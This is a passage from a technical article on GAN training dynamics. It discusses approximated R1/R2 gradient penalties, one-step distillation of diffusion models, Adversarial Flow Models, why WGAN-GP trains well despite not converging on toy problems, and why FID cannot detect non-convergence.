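For a curved discriminator, the approximation matches R1 only when the noise is weak. To leading order the penalty is λσ²E[‖∇ₓD‖²], but terms proportional to σ⁴ also penalize curvature. With the Dirac-GAN data and D(x) = ψx², the slope at the data point is zero for every ψ, so R1 has no effect. The approximation equals 3λσ⁴ψ² and still pulls ψ towards zero. It therefore works against energy solutions, in which the score curves upwards away from the data and which exact R1 does not penalize.

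Lin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates images and videos. They first trained a copy to generate in one step, which gave blurry results, and then improved it through adversarial training against a discriminator of about the same size. Without the approximated penalty, the discriminator's loss fell to zero and the generator produced plain colored images. With the penalty, training stayed stable long enough to produce a model that generates two-second 1280×720 videos in one step.

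In paired comparisons, human raters preferred the one-step model's images to those of the original 25-step diffusion model for visual fidelity, by 37 percentage points. They preferred the original model's images for structural correctness, by 13 points, and for agreement with the text prompt, by 8. The video results were similar, but with a larger loss of structural correctness.

The discriminator's loss of zero means that it separated real from generated samples perfectly. At an equilibrium it would score every sample 0 and have a loss of log 4 ≈ 1.39, so this collapse was probably not a slow spiral around an equilibrium. The penalty made training possible by preventing perfect separation, an effect that a Jacobian at equilibrium does not capture. The researchers stopped training the image model after only 350 generator updates because quality then began to degrade. Its success therefore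 shows that the penalty delayed failure, but not that the parameters converged.

*SeedVR2* (2025), which sharpens low-quality video in one step, builds on this method and also relies on the approximated penalty.

### A case where both penalties were not enough

*Adversarial Flow Models* combines the relativistic loss with approximated versions of R1 and R2, as in R3GAN, but uses a standard transformer instead of a convolutional network. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths tested, which correspond to γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 1. After 20 epochs on ImageNet at 256×256, the FID was between 172 and 178.

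They attribute the failure to the fact that many mappings from noise to images produce the same distribution of images, so the generator can keep drifting from one to another. To prevent this, they added a loss that penalizes the squared distance between the noise z and the image G(z), which favors one particular mapping. With a suitable weight on this loss, the FID after 20 epochs fell to about 54. After 100 epochs, it was 29.4 with a constant weight and about 8.5 when the weight decreased during training.

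The explanation is compatible with theorem 4.1 but claims more than the theorem proves. Neither R1 nor R2 acts along the surface of equivalent generators, and the theorem limits how far the parameters can move along that surface only if they start close to it. The search was also narrow, covering three penalty strengths within a factor of five, whereas R3GAN's settings differed by a factor of 3,000 between datasets.

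The relativistic loss leaves another direction undamped. Adding a constant to D doesn't change the loss, so all the scores can drift up or down together. *Adversarial Flow Models* adds the penalty 0.01·E[(D(x) + D(G(z)))²], which keeps the scores centered at 0.

The largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step, and a deeper version reached 1.94. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reached 1.29 on the same benchmark.

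### Why WGAN-GP trains well

WGAN-GP cannot converge on the Dirac-GAN, yet it works well on real data. Mescheder and colleagues found that it behaved surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, where it reached similar scores with one and with five discriminator updates. Huang and colleagues compared models on stacked MNIST, and WGAN-GP produced 959 of the 1,000 kinds of image, more than StyleGAN2. It remains a common baseline for new methods.

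Mescheder and colleagues suggest that WGAN-GP may circle the equilibrium so closely that its images still look good. The large overshoot on the Dirac-GAN does not rule this out, because it occurs only in one dimension.

Suppose instead that the data sit at the origin of a space with two or more dimensions, the generator outputs a point θ, and D(x) = ψᵀx. With the Wasserstein loss and a target slope of g₀, the differential equations are

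dθ/dt = −ψ,
dψ/dt = θ − γ(‖ψ‖ − g₀)ψ/‖ψ‖.

The training equations have a solution in which θ and ψ rotate at a constant speed, at right angles to each other. The slope ψ always has length g₀, so the penalty's gradient is zero, and the generator circles the data at distance g₀. Computing the eigenvalues in a rotating frame shows that this circle attracts nearby trajectories for every γ > 0. If the discriminator learns n times as fast as the generator, the radius shrinks to g₀/√n.

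With WGAN-GP's usual target of 1, the generator therefore stays at a distance of 1 from the data. This error is large on a toy problem but tiny for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, typically scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A distance of 1 spread evenly over these values changes each by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. A model with a single data point is far from a real GAN, but it shows how training could fail to converge without visibly affecting the images.

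Their alternative explanation is that WGAN-GP converges on real data, to either an energy solution or a full-rank solution. Their experiments on points from a circle support this. The measurements by Berard and colleagues on images fit it less well, because they found the generator at a saddle point of its loss, which cannot happen at either kind of solution. The stable endpoints in those measurements also don't rule out small cycles under ordinary training, because the runs used the extragradient method, which damps rotation by itself.

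WGAN-GP may also never come near the point where its penalty is not smooth, which is where the discriminator's slope is zero. If the generator cannot match the data exactly, the discriminator can keep a slope close to 1 between real and generated samples, and the penalty is smooth there. On the Dirac-GAN, WGAN-GP fails at an equilibrium with a perfect generator, which training on images may never approach.

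### What image scores cannot show

Mescheder and colleagues used two-dimensional data because no available measure reliably detects a failure to converge in high dimensions. The Inception Score and FID assess a generator at one moment, so they cannot distinguish parameters that have settled from parameters that are still moving through equally good generators. Researchers also usually report the best version from a run. *Adversarial Flow Models*, for example, gives each model's FID at the epoch where it was lowest, so the results would not show any later worsening.

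A better score also does not show that the penalty improved the eigenvalues. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss of WGAN-GP but kept the architecture, optimizer settings and gradient penalty the same. After 20 epochs, the FID on CIFAR-10 was 60.0 with the original loss and 44.2 with the changed one. On 64×64 images of bedrooms, it was 102.5 with the original loss and 28.4 with the changed one, a far larger gap than the gain from changing the loss in the R3GAN face experiments. After so few epochs, this gap may reflect how quickly the generator approaches the data more than how it behaves once it gets there.

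To separate these effects, one could start several runs from the same well-trained GAN, vary only γ, and track the unaveraged parameters. If R1 acts as the local theory describes, removing it should make the parameters rotate more or drift away, even if FID barely changes at first. If R1 helps only early in training, removing it would make little difference.
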